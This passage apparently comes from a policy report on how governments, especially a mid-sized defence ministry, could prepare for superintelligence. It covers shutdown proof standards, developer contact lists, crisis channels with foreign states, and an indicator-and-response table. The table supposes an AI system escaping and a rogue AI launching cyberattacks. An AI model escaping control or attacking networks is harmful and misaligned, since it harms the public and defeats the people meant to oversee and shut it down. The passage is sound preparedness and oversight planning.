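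The standard of proof is more of a problem. Wasinger and Yang would allow a shutdown only if independent verification confirmed an imminent threat to human existence and no safer alternative remained. That standard may be impossible to meet early in a crisis, when a shutdown might do the most good. RAND's participants learned only after a week that AI was responsible. A law could require less evidence to pause one data centre for a day than to close twenty for a month.

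Officials would also need to know which companies to call. The first is the model's developer, followed by the businesses whose computers the model might be using. Smith and colleagues' participants added the makers of robots and connected vehicles, many of which are foreign companies. A list of names and telephone numbers is easy to write, but people change jobs, so somebody should test the numbers every month.

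Foreign governments need clear messages that reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off the coast of Norway and feared it was an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the scientific launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the operators, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the alarm passed. A communication channel helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

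Wasinger and Yang would start with the countries that already share most intelligence with the United States, and set up a separate crisis channel with Beijing. They would build on a 2024 agreement between the United States and China that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set an older model in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar promise about AI would let a government report its own accident without appearing to confess to an attack. Officials could draft the message now, leaving spaces for the location of the system and the computers they want the other government to switch off.

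### Ten people and one year

A country with capable armed forces and several large data centres, but no leading AI developer, could have ten people in its defence ministry spend one year planning for superintelligence, at a cost of about $3 million. A year is enough time for a first plan. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, wanted an official European report on AGI preparedness within about six months.

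The team has ten people. One leads it, three follow indicators, two work with companies and government lawyers, two run exercises, one deals with allies, and one has the job of arguing that the others are wrong.

From January to March, they search the ministry's ten largest plans for assumptions about AI. By June they have chosen their indicators, and the minister has approved an action for each. They hold an exercise in September with the minister present, correct what went wrong, and hold another in November. By December they have a written contingency plan that names a person for every action.

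| What the team observes | What the ministry has agreed to do | Value if superintelligence never comes |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer's agents finish 70% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without help, twice OpenAI's October 2026 figure | Within a month, review every plan that assumes slower progress | High, because those plans need updating anyway |
| A developer reserves its strongest model for internal use for more than three months | Ask allies' AI testing institutes for a briefing and speed up repairs to exposed networks | High, because the repairs also stop today's criminals |
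| A rival builds a huge computing site with no obvious customers | Ask allies for their assessment and give the minister the innocent explanations too | Moderate, because the site may have another military use |
| A rival's leading AI researchers stop publishing | Assign an intelligence officer to investigate for 60 days, and buy no weapons in response | Moderate, because the officer may uncover another secret project |
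| Nobody can identify the source of a severe cyberattack | Switch to backup communications, call the main AI developers, and accuse no state before analysts have considered a rogue AI | High, because false accusations are dangerous in any crisis |
| A developer or ally reports that an AI system has escaped | Call the cyber agency and data centres within an hour, ask the prime minister to decide on a shutdown, and send the prepared messages abroad | Partial, because the contacts help in other emergencies but the messages do not |

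The first actions have to use few resources because false alarms will be common. If each of the six indicators has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Most of the responses take only some staff time, but shutting down a data centre takes more, so the plan requires the prime minister to hear from the developer and a second, independent source first, unless the system is already causing serious harm.

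RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls investments "no regret" if they would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Most of the team's work fits this description. Better disease surveillance would too, although that is a job for the health ministry. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the capabilities its exercise suggested. Smith and colleagues' participants also wanted to understand a rogue AI's psychology, but a team of ten can leave that research to universities.

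The ministry has no right to inspect American or Chinese developers, so three of its indicators depend partly on what other governments choose to share. In return, it can offer to test the shutdown procedure at its own data centres and give allies the results, including the failures.

The minister should decide in January what will happen to the team at the end of the year, before its members become attached to their jobs. If no indicator has crossed its threshold by December, three people could stay to update the plan and keep testing the telephone numbers.
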